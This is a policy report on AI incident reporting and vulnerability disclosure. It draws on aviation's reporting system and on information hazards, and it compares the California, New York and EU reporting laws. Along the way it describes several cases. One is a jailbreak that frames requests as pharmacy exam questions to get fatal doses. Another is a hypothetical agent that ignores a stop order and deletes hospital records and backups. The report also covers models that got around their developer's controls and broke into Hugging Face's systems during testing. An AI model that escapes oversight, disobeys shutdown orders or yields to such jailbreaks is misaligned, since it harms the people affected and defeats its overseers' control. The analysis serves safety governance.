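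Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew who make a mistake can fill in a form describing what happened. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, stamped with the date. If the FAA later opens a case over the event, a pilot can show this stamped slip to claim limited protection from penalties. The FAA also cannot use the report as evidence unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

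Suppose three crews report within a month that they almost turned onto the wrong taxiway at the same airport, because a sign is hard to see at night. The analysts notice the pattern and send an alert to the airport and the FAA, with the crews' accounts but not their names. NASA can't order the airport to move the sign, but the airport now knows about the danger and knows that the FAA does too. Less urgent lessons go into a monthly newsletter and a database that anyone can search.

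The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has taken in more than two million since it began. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't show how common a hazard is. The AIID has the same weakness, but it matters less here because the airport can fix the sign without knowing how many pilots it has confused. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better cockpit warnings, engines and training all contributed, so the effect of the reports is hard to isolate.

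### Whether the model would work for AI

McGregor argues that AI needs aviation's blameless culture, in which people treat the first failure as a chance to learn. After eight years of running the AIID, he admits that the incident-sharing network of companies and governments he hoped for has not appeared. He blames liability more than secrecy, because a victim's lawyer could use a company's frank account of how its product hurt someone.

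A pilot who reports a personal mistake fears losing a licence, and the FAA offers protection from that penalty in exchange for the report. An AI company would be reporting on its own product and has more to fear from lawsuits, which a regulator's promise can't stop. The same bargain would therefore protect a developer much less than it protects a pilot, unless Congress also kept the reports out of court.

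The second difference is that frontier AI has far fewer possible reporters. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report about a missed altitude could have come from almost any of them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so anonymity would be as hard to keep as it is among the Frontier Model Forum's six members. Removing the model's version from a report would help hide the developer, but it would also remove one of the details other companies need most.

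One way around this is to collect reports mainly from the thousands of businesses that use AI models, which see failures the developer may never hear about. The software company in the database example could stay anonymous while its report named the model, just as a pilot's report can name the type of aircraft. The developer, like an aircraft manufacturer, would receive alerts about its product without having to admit to anything. The developer's contracts with customers would have to allow such reports.

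Failures inside the developers would still need another reporting route. Engineers could report them, as pilots do, but on a five-person project the company might easily work out who had written to the host. Engineers would need protection from dismissal as well as anonymity, and the host would have to keep trade secrets out of its alerts. Some companies would probably agree to such reporting only if their competitors did too.

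The host should be able to understand the reports but should neither regulate the companies nor compete with them. MITRE comes fairly close, since it already handles anonymised AI incidents, though it has no penalties to waive as an incentive to report. It offers members access to each other's records, which may attract banks and hospitals more than a frontier developer that thinks it already knows more than they do. Voluntary reporting would also have to coexist with legal duties to report the worst incidents. Dixon and Frase (2024) favour such a mixture in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, after examining how other industries handle incident reporting.

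A scheme for AI would also need a narrower definition of a near miss. Every request that a filter blocks could in theory have led to harm, and at the NIST workshop McGregor described the volume of misuse as "approaching an infinity". But a blocked request usually means that the safeguard worked. A better definition would require that at least one safeguard failed and that the harm, had it happened, would have been serious. The case of the agent that nearly deleted the customer database would qualify, because the company's permissions should have stopped the agent before the engineer had to.

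## Deciding how soon and how widely to disclose

An exchange that receives a flaw report or an incident record has to decide who else should see it, and when. In the earlier example, a researcher finds that a model will list fatal doses of common medicines if the request looks like a pharmacy exam question. If she tells only the model's developer, other companies' models may remain open to the same trick, but if she tells everyone, someone planning a poisoning can read about it too.

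Wider disclosure would let other developers test their models and give the first developer a reason to hurry. It would also warn parents and hospitals about a product they use. But it could teach the trick to people who would not have thought of it themselves, and even a private warning can leak.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) surveys exceptions to the common presumption that knowledge is good. It defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. *Types of information hazards* lists Bostrom's definitions. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. So can a general idea without details, or drawing attention to something already known. In the pharmacy case, deleting the exact prompt from a report removes the hazardous data but leaves the hazardous idea that exam questions work.

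Disclosure can also show abusers how a developer caught them. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" introduced Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles, and found that the articles that got past the paper's own detector were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way, which is a reason to keep it private.

### A suspected leak from an early-warning programme

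Microsoft gives security companies early details of flaws in its products so they can prepare protections for their customers. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that members of this programme, which included at least a dozen Chinese companies, received these details at least 24 hours before the public.

In July 2025, hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. According to Cyber Security News, Microsoft saw the first attempts on 7 July, the day it sent programme members their last notice before the patch. ProPublica reports that the patch came out the next day. Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro, itself a member, thought that someone in the programme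 had most likely used the notice to build the attack. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers but said there were several theories about how they learned of the flaws, so nobody has established that there was a leak. Microsoft had also suspected Chinese members of leaks in 2012 and 2021.

Microsoft later stopped sending demonstration code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members now get a general description of the flaw when the patch comes out. Under a 2021 Chinese law, companies must report a flaw to a ministry within 48 hours, so a Chinese member could pass on a warning by obeying the law.

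### Whether publication helps defenders less in AI

AI researchers borrowed many of their ideas about disclosure from software security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that those ideas may not fit AI. In their framework, publication does little harm if attackers would have found the information anyway or can't use it. It does a lot of good if it tells defenders something new and there is a solution that can reach everyone who needs it.

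Software flaws do well by this standard because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Misuse of AI often exploits people's habits instead. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone, exploiting the way people recognise one another by voice, which no company can patch. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software.

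The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports part of this argument. Role-play, one of the oldest tricks against chatbots, still worked on Claude in 2025, so developers can't remove every weakness they learn about. But Shevlane and Dafoe were writing mainly about research papers and downloadable models. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter and protect all its users the same day, without waiting for anyone to install an update. A warning about a jailbreak on such a model may therefore be useful to defenders, even if the filter is imperfect.

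Software has also become a less reassuring comparison. *FORGE* (2026) reports that an AI system called CVE-GENIE reproduced 51% of 841 published software flaws, at an average cost of $2.77. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes how such a system divides the work among several AI agents. CVE-GENIE failed on 110 flaws because it couldn't set up the software, and on another 198 because it ran out of time or money, so its success rate may rise as models improve.

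Attackers are also exploiting flaws earlier. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time from a patch's release to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the latest estimate at minus seven days, so attacks now begin, on average, a week before the patch. This average covers only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. When attackers already know about a flaw, keeping defenders uninformed protects very little.

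Shevlane and Dafoe say publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it. AI probably shifts this zone towards less skilled attackers, because amateurs can now use it to turn a description into a working attack, while experts can use it to find more flaws without relying on publications. A reporter should therefore worry more about informing amateurs who have a good model than about informing a foreign intelligence service.

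### Whether disclosure makes vendors faster

In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) found that vendors responded quickly to immediate disclosure, but that attacks also became more frequent. In a later study, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

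The raw data are less clear. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the group's records from 2001 to 2003, and the curves did not support the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. A simple plot can mislead, though, because if researchers mostly publish minor flaws and report the dangerous ones privately, vendors will seem slow to fix published flaws even if publicity makes them hurry. The later study is better evidence because it tried to account for such differences, but it is still about software vendors more than twenty years ago.

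Theory also supports setting a deadline. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a vendor that chooses when to release a patch and a public body that chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. The vendor bears only part of its users' losses, so it typically takes longer than is best for society. The public body can shorten the secrecy period to push the vendor to release the patch sooner. AI developers have the same incentive to delay, since most of the harm from a jailbreak falls on other people.

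### How often two people find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret works only until attackers find it themselves. Two studies tried to measure how often separate parties find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 attack tools that a private group had built between 2002 and 2016 to exploit flaws that had no patch, and counted how many of those flaws someone else later found and made public. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports among 2,679 serious flaws in the records of four software projects.

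| Study | Flaws | Found by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Private group's collection | 0.87% within 90 days, 5.76% within a year, 40% over 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL | 3.5% |
| Herr and colleagues | All four projects | 12.7% |

The figures conflict less than they seem to. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build attack tools look for different flaws, and use different methods, than people who report to vendors. Someone who reports a flaw in Chrome competes with many others searching the same program, often with similar software. Duplicates can also be overcounted. Herr and colleagues first published higher rates, then found that Google's own testing software had generated many of the Chrome duplicates. An exchange that counts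 repeated jailbreaks would have to watch for the same mistake.

AI seems to have sharply raised the rate of duplicate reports. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, wrote in a message quoted by Willison (2026) that the kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day in early 2026. Duplicates were arriving daily, which had never happened before. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that about a third of the valid security flaws in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are reported by more than one person. A Red Hat engineer on the oss-sec mailing list described the same pattern among flaws that were still supposed to be secret.

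Linux has changed its rules in response. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, requires anyone who used AI to find a flaw to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, often on the same day. The finder should still not publish the code that triggers the flaw, but should give it to maintainers privately if they ask. Coopersmith (2026), posting in the same discussion as Bagnall, reports that maintainers of several programs that run the internet's address system have reached similar views.

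Agreements to delay disclosure can break down. Linux developers had agreed to keep a serious flaw called Dirty Frag secret until 12 May 2026, but it became public on 7 May, before full patches were ready. Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure* reports that a developer called Trevor worked out related attack methods from public changes to the code while studying another flaw.

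Secrecy may still be useful. Bagnall points out that AI also makes it easier to turn a patch into an attack, so it matters more that everyone receives the patch at the same time. In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, the developer Greg Dahlman argues that AI has made flaws much easier to find without making them equally easy to repair, and that shorter periods of secrecy won't change this. Both are right about software. There are no comparable figures for jailbreaks, but an exchange could start producing them by recording when two people report the same jailbreak.

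### A simple model

The choice of recipients depends on the net benefit of sharing the warning, which is the harm it helps recipients avoid minus the probability of a leak times the harm a leak would do. If each of *n* recipients independently leaks with probability *q*, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a jailbreak affects six developers, and each would avoid one unit of harm if it learned about the problem. Another 94 organisations would avoid only 0.05 units each, because they can do little except watch for suspicious requests. Each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the report. A leak would cause 20 units of harm before the repair and 2 units after it.

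| | Tell 6 developers | Tell all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | 6.0 | 10.7 |
| Chance of a leak | 5.9% | 63.4% |
| Net benefit before the repair | +4.8 | −2.0 |
| Net benefit after the repair | +5.9 | +9.4 |

Before the repair, telling the other 94 organisations adds 4.7 units of benefit but 11.5 units of expected harm. After the repair, the added harm falls to about 1.2 units, and telling everyone is clearly better. When to disclose therefore matters as much as whom to tell, and the right time to tell more organisations is usually once a repair is made.

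Publishing before a repair can be worthwhile if enough people benefit. If publishing made the full 20 units of harm certain, it would still be better than telling only the six developers if at least about 377 other organisations gained 0.05 units each. Anthropic's public list of fake dating apps is an example, since any user could recognise an app by its name, while fraudsters learned little from the list. A long private mailing list can be a poor compromise, because it has a high chance of leaking and helps far fewer people than publication would.

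### What the model leaves out

A leak does less additional harm if attackers would have rediscovered the jailbreak anyway. If the chance of rediscovery were a third, the expected harm of a leak would fall from 20 units to about 13. Telling all 100 organisations would then give a net benefit of +2.2, still less than the +5.2 from telling six. Telling everyone would be better only if that chance were above about 59%. Even Samba's rediscovery rate is well below that, and it is based on people who reported flaws, who may differ from those who would abuse them. But rediscovery also makes silence riskier, because the organisations left out get no warning if an attacker finds the flaw independently.

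**Uneven trust.** If one of the six developers had a 30% chance of leaking, the net benefit of telling all six would fall from +4.8 to −0.7. Leaving that developer out would raise it to +4.0, but its users would remain exposed. Microsoft handled this problem by sending some members less information and sending it later. The formula also doesn't account for leaks that are linked. For example, a dozen companies under the same reporting law could all pass a warning to the same ministry.

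**A lasting interest in secrecy.** Leaking a jailbreak that works on downloaded AI models doesn't become much less harmful after a repair, since nobody can repair the existing copies. The same is true of leaking a detection method that a developer still uses. The model's assumption about repairs is wrong in both cases.

Some recipients may even prefer that a flaw go unrepaired. Intelligence agencies use secret flaws to break into foreign systems, and Ablon and Bogart found that the flaws they studied stayed useful for 6.9 years on average. They note that keeping a flaw secret may do the public little harm if others seldom find it, but that even a small chance of an adversary finding it could have severe consequences. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if rediscovery is rare enough, a US government review acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose flaws that the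 National Security Agency holds. Developers should therefore never wait for a government's permission to make their own repairs.

Even if nobody leaks anything, sharing warnings more widely can lead recipients to miss the ones that matter to them, because their time is limited. A company that receives a hundred warnings a week, of which two concern its products, may overlook both.

### Release in three stages

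The model and its gaps suggest that an exchange should tell affected parties first, then trusted defenders, then the public. The times below are suggestions, which it should adjust once it has some experience.

| Stage | Who learns | What they get | What starts it | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies that can repair the problem, and identifiable victims | Everything they need to reproduce it or protect themselves | A credible report | 24 hours after the report |
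| 2 | Security firms, businesses that build on the model, other developers | The general method and how to detect it, without a working prompt | A tested repair, signs of active use, or a second independent report | 14 days after the report |
| 3 | The public | What happened, who was at risk and what users can do | Repair in place, or widespread attacks that users can guard against | 90 days after the report |

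In the pharmacy case, the researcher's report goes on the first day to every developer whose model might respond to the trick. Within two weeks, companies that run companion apps for teenagers learn that exam questions can get a model to give fatal doses, so they can add their own filters. By the ninetieth day, the usual deadline for disclosing ordinary software flaws, the public learns that certain models gave such answers and which ones now refuse. The exact prompt stays private for as long as it works on a widely used model. Handling labels can mark each stage, from TLP:RED or TLP:AMBER at the start to TLP:CLEAR at the end.

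The disclosure deadline should run from the first report. The Linux kernel team allows up to seven days of secrecy, or fourteen in exceptional cases, but starts counting only when a fix exists. This works for Linux because its maintainers want to release fixes as soon as they can. An AI developer that wanted to avoid publicity could delay disclosure indefinitely by not finishing the fix.

Some events should speed up the stages. If criminals are already using the trick, potential victims need to know at once. If a second researcher reports it independently, a third may be about to publish it. Once the information has leaked, the exchange should tell all defenders the same day, because attackers may already have it.

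Someone also has to be able to overrule a company that wants to keep a report secret. The host could appoint a reviewer who has technical knowledge, doesn't work for any member and can see the whole report. A company that wanted more time would have to explain what harm the delay would prevent and when it expected the danger to pass. The reviewer could grant an extension of, say, 30 days, or order the release of a version without the dangerous details. If the reviewer did nothing, the report would go out on the original date, so that a busy reviewer wouldn't hold it up.

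### Biological information

Dangerous biological knowledge is the hardest case because there may never be a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine. A developer can stop its AI system from explaining how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but it can't withdraw the explanation from someone who has already read it, so in the model the harm of a leak stays high indefinitely.

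The harm from a leak may also be vastly larger. If a leak caused 2,000 units of harm instead of 20, a single recipient with a 1% chance of leaking would add 20 units of expected harm while avoiding only one. Choosing recipients carefully won't help much in that case, so the sender has to reduce what a leak would reveal.

Most recipients need little of the science. Suppose a developer discovers in testing that its model can correct a mistake that usually defeats people trying to grow a certain virus. Other developers need to know which kind of question to test and whether a filter caught it. The public should learn that the model gave serious help with a biological weapon and that the developer has restricted it. Only the government may need the full exchange, including the correction, because its specialists can judge whether the answer is right and whether anyone is looking for it. Naming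 the virus publicly could do harm even without the correction, by showing would-be attackers where to look, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Shared guidance, such as the Frontier Model Forum's on dual-use biology prompts, also lets a developer improve its safeguards without learning how another company's model failed.

Secrecy has drawbacks in biology too. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication may be worthwhile when scientists could develop an effective treatment within a reasonable time. Those scientists would need details. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch, because nobody outside a developer could correct its few biologists if they misjudged whether an answer was dangerous. At least one independent biologist should therefore examine each case.

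By default, the technical details should stay secret until the reviewer and an outside biologist agree to release them, which is the reverse of the default for jailbreaks. A missed deadline should not release them automatically. Knowing only that the model failed helps an attacker much less, so the 90-day deadline can still apply to a short public statement about the failure.

### When a company calls embarrassment a hazard

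Any rule that allows secrecy for dangerous information also gives companies a respectable reason to hide information that merely makes them look bad. Bostrom's categories don't prevent this, because they include "embarrassment hazard", which is listed in the table of his types on the Alignment Forum's *Information Hazards* page. A company that hides a humiliating failure is, in that broad sense, avoiding an information hazard. An exchange should accept only harm to other people as a reason for secrecy.

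The embarrassing part of a report is often separate from the dangerous part. Anthropic's admission that further prompting had overcome Claude's refusal of a surveillance request was embarrassing but of little use to an attacker. The wording of those prompts might have been more useful, but a company can withhold such wording and still publish the failure.

The reviewer should ask the company to name the people who could be harmed, explain how the information would help an attacker, and say which sentences create the danger. A company that can't answer is probably protecting its reputation. It is also suspicious when a company describes in detail the biology tests its model passed but calls the failed ones too dangerous to discuss, because a test's method is about as sensitive whether the model passes or fails.

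The host could publish how many reports each member asked to keep secret, for how long, and how often the reviewer disagreed. With only six members, a high number would soon attract questions. That might unfairly penalise a company that does more biological testing than the others, so the figures should count biology reports separately.

Review can't help when a company never submits a report. Outside researchers provide some protection against this, as long as developers let them publish their findings after a fixed deadline.

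## Reporting incidents to governments

The law may require a developer to report a failure to the government even if the developer would rather not share it with an exchange. California, New York and the European Union have enacted such requirements for the most capable AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also describes an Illinois law that covers incident reporting.

### What the laws require

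The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published as the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

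In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report incidents. The European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance that this duty is separate from Article 73, which covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines, and its *Safety & Security Chapter* gives developers one way to comply. Developers that haven't signed the code must still report without undue delay, but they have no fixed number of days.

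| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches |
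| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What is confidential | Reports are exempt from public-records requests | The same | The Act's confidentiality rules cover reports |
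| What is published | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | The code requires no summary of incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |

Both states also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports go to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police.

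Both states require reports of only four kinds of incident, all narrowly defined. Two cover only incidents that cause death or bodily injury, one through unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the other through loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a foreign government copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, neither state would require a report of the theft alone.

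Fines in both states apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller developers also have to report. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of revenue, so the embarrassment of a public case may deter it more than the fine.

The thresholds based on computing power may also become outdated. The experts who drafted the EU code assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years. In the United States, the thresholds could instead cover too few models if developers learn to build equally dangerous ones with less computing power. California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027.

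As of December 2026, none of the three authorities appears to have published a summary of the reports it has received. California's first summary is due from January 2027.

### One accident, three deadlines

Suppose an AI agent, built on a San Francisco developer's released model, maintains the computers of a hospital in Lisbon. On 1 March 2027, it ignores an order to stop and deletes the system that tracks patients' medicines, along with the backups. A patient dies after receiving the wrong dose. That afternoon, the hospital tells the developer what happened, but the developer's engineers don't confirm until 12 March that the agent ignored the order. The model is also available in New York, and neither California's law nor New York's depends on where the harm occurred.

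| Version of the accident | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 16 March, or 27 March if discovery means confirmation | 4 March | 3 March |
| The backups survive, but the patient dies | 16 or 27 March | 4 March | 11 March |
| The backups survive and nobody is hurt | No duty | No duty | Probably no duty |
| A criminal directs the agent, the backups survive and the patient dies | Probably no duty | Probably no duty | 6 March |

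The laws differ most in the last row. The EU code covers incidents to which a model contributed directly or indirectly, so it includes misuse. The states' loss-of-control category probably doesn't cover an agent following a criminal's instructions, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. Neither state defines loss of control, so even in the first version the developer could argue that an agent that disobeyed one instruction was malfunctioning rather than out of control.

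New York's wording leaves less room for delay than California's. The hospital's account on 1 March probably gives the developer reason to believe that an incident occurred, so the developer can't wait for its engineers to finish investigating. If the same agent works in other hospitals and could delete their systems too, the developer should also warn an authority by 2 March under the states' 24-hour rule.

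### Whether OpenAI had to report the July 2026 incident

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test in July 2026 included the released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*.

California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. SB 53 covers frontier models used internally, and its reporting form includes a question about internal use, so an incident involving an unreleased model can be reportable. The obstacle was the law's definition of an incident. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes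 that three of the four categories of incident don't apply and that it is unclear whether the fourth, deception, does. The models got around OpenAI's controls, but a lawyer could dispute whether they deceived OpenAI to do so and whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. OpenAI might have mentioned the break-in there, but these summaries are a poor substitute for an incident report.

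New York's law was not yet in force, and its identical definition would probably have led to the same result. However, the New York office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it may be able to close some of the gap without waiting for the legislature.

The EU code explicitly covers cyberattacks and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. OpenAI therefore had a fairly clear reason to tell the AI Office about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased model, even though it carried out most of the break-in. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The code includes a commitment to reporting along "the entire model lifecycle", including development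 before release, but under its own terms the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict.

The Commission could not yet have enforced the duty in July. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the rules applied from 2 August 2025 but the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Reports to the AI Office are also confidential, so the absence of a public report doesn't show whether OpenAI reported the incident to the office.

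The incident increased support for stronger rules in California. OpenAI itself called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should not have vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That bill would have required notice within 72 hours of events that raised the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

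### Whether federal rules would displace the states' rules

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress could override them. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract might override the duty to report.

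Both states have also prepared for federal rules that would coexist with their own. Each can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are about as strict as the state's or stricter, and developers can then choose to follow it instead. Unlike California, New York still requires copies of the developer's reports. A developer that chooses the federal version but doesn't meet its requirements breaks state law, so even federal guidance that carries no penalties could become enforceable.

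The national reporting standards that the White House task force is working on could qualify if the government made them strict enough and published them as guidance. Because the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is private, its standards could qualify only if a federal agency adopted them.

China's approach centers instead on misuse and illegal content. Its 2023 measures on public generative AI services require providers to act against illegal content and users' illegal activities, and to report both to the authorities. A provider would probably have to report the man in the hypothetical bank fraud under China's rules but not under California's.

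### Reporting before anyone is hurt

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a US system in which developers would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident, even if nobody had died.

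For example, suppose a developer claims that its model can't help someone without hacking expertise attack critical infrastructure. After release, it discovers that the model is helping such a person attack an electricity substation. The claim is now in doubt, so the developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours, whether or not the attack succeeds. The agency would help contain the danger and could then investigate the cause, with access to the developer's documents and the model. If it found a weakness that other developers shared, it could require all of them to fix it.

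Ortega draws on nuclear power, aviation and biological research, where companies already report failures that hurt nobody. In 2024, a US nuclear plant notified its regulator that a secondary containment facility had stopped working for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. A law like SB 53 would not have required the plant to report this.

Under the proposal, a developer could make fewer claims so that fewer events would count as incidents. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims could produce a flood of reports. Anthropic's study of a year's bans included accounts that had used Claude to develop hacking tools. If each of those accounts counted as an incident, Anthropic alone would file about eleven reports a week.

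The proposal also covers only publicly available models, so it would not have applied to much of what happened in July. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. They should, because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased.

### The dispute over mandatory reporting

The Frontier Model Forum also objects that broad definitions produce so many reports that officials may miss the serious ones, and that vague ones lead companies to report different things. It would have companies share near misses and other early warnings voluntarily.

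The warning about volume is a fair criticism of Ortega's broadest version, but California and New York set their thresholds so high that a year's summary might contain no incidents. Officials would then learn little from it about whether models were becoming safer.

The objection to early deadlines carries little weight against the three existing laws, because they require few details in the first report. California and New York require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether internal use was involved, and developers can amend the report later. The EU code does not require a root-cause analysis in the first report. Under the code, developers then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Even a 24-hour deadline is reasonable if developers can answer "we don't know yet" on the form.

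Voluntary sharing also tends to leave out what companies find most embarrassing. OpenAI published an account of the July break-in, but by then Hugging Face already knew it had been attacked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. They may have known and kept quiet, in which case a reporting duty would help. But they may not have known until OpenAI's case prompted them to look, and a reporting duty wouldn't help with incidents a company hasn't noticed.

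When a reporting deadline starts at the discovery of an incident, a company can benefit from not looking for incidents. The EU code addresses this by requiring developers to search for them in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It also requires developers to tell users and businesses how to report problems. California and New York give officials another source by accepting reports from the public, but neither state requires anyone to review those reports.

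A good threshold would be lower than the states' and more specific than Ortega's. Governments could require developers to report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside its test environment, or someone steals a frontier model's weights, even if nobody is hurt and the model is unreleased. This would cover the July break-in but not every fraudster's request for a phishing page. It would also have covered an earlier warning. Constantin reports that an internal OpenAI team noticed models reaching the open internet in late May. Seventy-two hours for a short notice and 30 days for a fuller account would probably be enough.

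### Keeping the duty separate from the forum

A reporting duty need not damage voluntary sharing if the duty depends on what happened and not on what a company told others. Suppose a developer asks other developers about forty accounts that sent similar questions about a virus. Asking would not start the reporting deadline under either state's law, because suspicious questions aren't a critical safety incident. If the accounts turned out to belong to people who had released the virus and killed someone, the developer might have to report, whether or not it had asked other developers about them.

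The recipient of a warning may have more to worry about than the sender, because New York's deadline can start when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, and the law doesn't specify where those facts must come from. If one developer told the others that the hospital's agent sometimes switched to their models, the message could start their deadlines, so a cautious lawyer might advise them not to read such messages. The New York office could prevent this by issuing a rule that gives recipients, say, three days to check their own records before the deadline starts, which would give them a reason to read the message and check promptly.

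The host of the forum should have no duty to pass members' messages to a regulator, and regulators should not attend the forum's meetings. The developer should file its own report, based on the company's records instead of the forum's discussion. Sending a warning to the forum first should not extend the reporting deadline, or companies would use the forum to delay reporting.

### What authorities should send back

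Under California's SB 53, officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies. Neither law sets out a way to warn other developers, who may have the same weakness. Those developers would learn about incidents mainly from the anonymised yearly summary. An incident that California reviewed just after one summary would not appear until the next, almost a year later.

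The authority should warn other developers within days of a dangerous failure. After the hospital accident, it could tell them that an agent had ignored a stop order while deleting files, which tools and permissions the agent had, and how to test for the same behaviour. They wouldn't need the names of the hospital or the developer. The authority could send the warning through the Forum without joining it, so members could receive the warning without exposing their discussions to the government.

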